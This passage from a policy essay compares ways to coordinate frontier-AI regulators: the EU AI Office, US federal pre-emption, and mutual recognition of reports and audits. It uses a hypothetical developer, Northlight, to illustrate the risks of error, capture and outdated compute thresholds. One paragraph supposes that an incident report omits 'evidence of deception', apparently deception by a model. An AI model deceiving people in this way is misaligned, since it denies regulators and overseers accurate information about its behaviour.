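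So under this design, regulators dispute which kinds of product and law each of them covers, instead of which country has authority. This is still an improvement for the most important question, whether the model itself is safe, because one body answers it for 27 countries and the EU's courts review its decisions.

The AI Office has had its full powers for only four months, so there is little evidence yet of how well it uses them. Its main weakness is probably a shortage of staff. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter supported the system. But in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the office needed far more people, with 100 in its AI safety unit and 200 working on the AI Act overall. They also found that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier, because staff were always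 working to urgent deadlines.

The Omnibus directs the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent, technically expert staff, but the recital on resources sets no number of staff. An understaffed AI Office would leave a gap in oversight across the whole EU, while an understaffed national authority leaves one only in its own country.

### Federal pre-emption

In the United States, Congress could displace the state laws with a federal law that sets either a minimum or a maximum standard. A minimum could, for example, require every developer to report within 72 hours and let Illinois add audits, while a maximum would bar Illinois from requiring more than the federal law does. Only a maximum would make the rules uniform, but it would also take protection away from states that already have it.

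The White House has tried to limit state laws without waiting for Congress. Government Technology reported in December 2025 that states could lose federal broadband money under an executive order against state AI regulation. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and New York still signed the RAISE Act that month, while Illinois passed its law the following summer. Another order created a voluntary federal regime for frontier models and left the choice of threshold to the director of the National Security Agency, according to Crowell & Moring. Because that regime is voluntary, it does not displace the states' mandatory rules.

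Congress has been reluctant to pre-empt state AI laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The debate has since turned to what a federal law should contain.

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not require evaluators of AI models to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. As drafted, the bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

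The critics' point about blocking is serious, because an agency may have to act before it can prove that a catastrophe is imminent. But none of the three state laws expressly lets a regulator block a dangerous model. Even a federal law with a demanding test for blocking could therefore add a power the states lack, while removing reporting or audit rules they have. Whether that would be an improvement depends on which state rules the law displaced, the part Anthropic said it would rewrite.

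The strongest argument for pre-emption is that one state's order to stop training a model would in effect apply to the whole country. A national decision-maker is better placed to weigh its effects. The argument is much weaker for reports and audits, because a developer can send Illinois an audit without changing anything in Ohio. Business groups and think tanks also cite the cost of complying with many laws, but three laws with nearly identical definitions are weak evidence of a large cost.

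The main risk of pre-emption is that Congress replaces working state rules with a weak federal law and then neglects it. Congress has long failed to pass a general privacy law, which suggests that it might be equally slow to correct a bad AI law.

### Recognising another regulator's report or audit

Regulators could keep their own laws but accept each other's paperwork. Each of the three states' laws already has a one-way version of this, a clause that lets a developer comply by following a federal standard the state has designated as equivalent. None of these clauses covers a report to another state, so California cannot use its clause to accept the report that Northlight sent to New York.

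The clauses also differ, although they look similar:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the state designate a federal standard that qualifies? | No, it may | No, it may | Yes |
| What the federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole act |
| Must the federal standard require independent audits? | No | No | Yes |
| Does the state still get a copy of the report? | Not required | Yes, at the same time as the federal authorities | Not required |

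If the federal government adopted a 72-hour reporting rule without audits, California and New York could accept it, but Illinois could not. Northlight would file one federal report, send a copy to New York and file again in Illinois. Even a system designed to avoid duplication can produce different results when each state decides what counts as equivalent.

Audits may be easier to share. From 2028, an Illinois auditor will check whether a large developer has complied with the state's rules on safety frameworks and model reports, which are almost the same as California's and New York's. The developer must publish the auditor's report with limited redactions. Officials in those two states can read it without any new law, and it would be good evidence of whether the company had broken their rules too.

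Several sources support this approach. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended incident reporting and independent assessment of models. The group behind it, which included legal scholars, advised California's governor. SB 53 cites the group's work. In its draft guidance, the European Commission tries to align incident reporting with a common framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Common forms and audit standards would make recognition much easier.

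There is no record yet of how well recognition works for frontier models. The best evidence so far that it could work is that the state laws are similar, since regulators can accept one another's documents more easily if the documents cover the same questions. The main risk is that if an auditor misses a problem, every state that relies on the audit will miss it too. The Illinois law forbids auditors to have a financial interest in the developer or to accept payment that depends on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

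### What each design can cure

| Design | Wording | Powers | Courts | Competence | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint investigation | No | No | No | Partly, if regulators agree who takes part | Partly, through discussion |
| Lead authority with binding disputes | No, it needs a common law first | No, it needs equal powers first | Partly, since private lawsuits continue | Mostly, except when the lead changes | Mostly, once there is a draft |
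| Central regulator | Yes, if it applies one law | Yes | Mostly | Mostly, except at the edges of its remit | Yes, between regions |
| Federal pre-emption | Yes, if the federal law is also a maximum | Only if the law equalises them | Partly, since federal courts can disagree | Only if the law names one enforcer | Only if there is one enforcer |
| Recognition of reports and audits | Partly, for paperwork | No | No | No | Partly, by giving everyone the same evidence |

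Pre-emption would remove fewer differences between states than its supporters often suggest. Congress could pass one law and let 50 attorneys general enforce it, as it did with children's online privacy. They would all use the same definition of an incident, but Texas might sue Northlight while Ohio accepted the company's promise to improve its tests. To remove that difference, Congress would also have to limit who can enforce the law.

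A central regulator prevents the most inconsistency, but only because the EU combined it with a single law, equal powers and one court system. A new federal agency that had to enforce three different state laws would be much less useful. Even the AI Office could treat two similar companies differently in different years, which the table does not show.

In Northlight's case, a shared statute would set the same deadlines and definition of an incident for every regulator. But however it was worded, reasonable officials could still disagree about whether the outage "caused" the patient's injury. Only a shared decision-maker, or a court whose rulings bind all the regulators, could give a single answer.

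### When a single regulator is wrong

A central regulator's single answer can be wrong. Suppose any regulator has a 20% chance of wrongly dismissing Northlight's incident as harmless. If three regulators judged the case independently, the chance that all three would make that mistake would be 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

The real advantage would be much smaller, because all the regulators would start from a report that Northlight had written, so their reviews would not be independent. If the company left out the evidence of deception, New York, Illinois and California would probably all miss it. A second regulator helps most when it has its own source of information, such as an auditor, a whistleblower or access to the model.

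Having several regulators also produces more false alarms. If each of three regulators independently has a 5% chance of wrongly trying to halt a safe model, there is about a 14% chance that at least one will (1 − 0.95³). That is tolerable for a fine or a request for documents, but more serious for an order to stop training, because the strictest regulator would decide for the whole country.

The other worry is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Frontier AI seems especially prone to it because there are few companies to regulate and the regulator depends on them for most of its information. The experts behind the EU Code expected its safety chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They also advised the AI Office to copy Britain's AI Security Institute, which has hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The advice is sensible, since few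 other people understand the models well enough, but it means many officials will have former colleagues at the companies they supervise.

The Commission also has more than one goal. The Omnibus that strengthened the AI Office gives competitiveness and innovation as reasons for several of its other changes. A body that wants European AI companies to grow may hesitate to burden them, though this is not evidence of capture. With several regulators, a company seeking leniency would have to persuade all of them, and an official who gave in would risk embarrassment if another did not.

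Separate regulators can make the same mistake if they copy the same text. All three states use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with less computing power. A dangerous model below the threshold would not be covered by any of the three laws. The EU may have the opposite problem, since the Code's experts warned that the EU's lower threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier.

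California has a procedure for finding such mistakes. Its Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and it has been collecting public comments through its web page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The legislature would have to adopt any changes. New York's first annual report, which can recommend changes to that state's law, is due in 2028, and Illinois's in 2029. If California corrects its threshold first, Northlight's next model could count as a frontier model there a year or two before it does in New York or Illinois.
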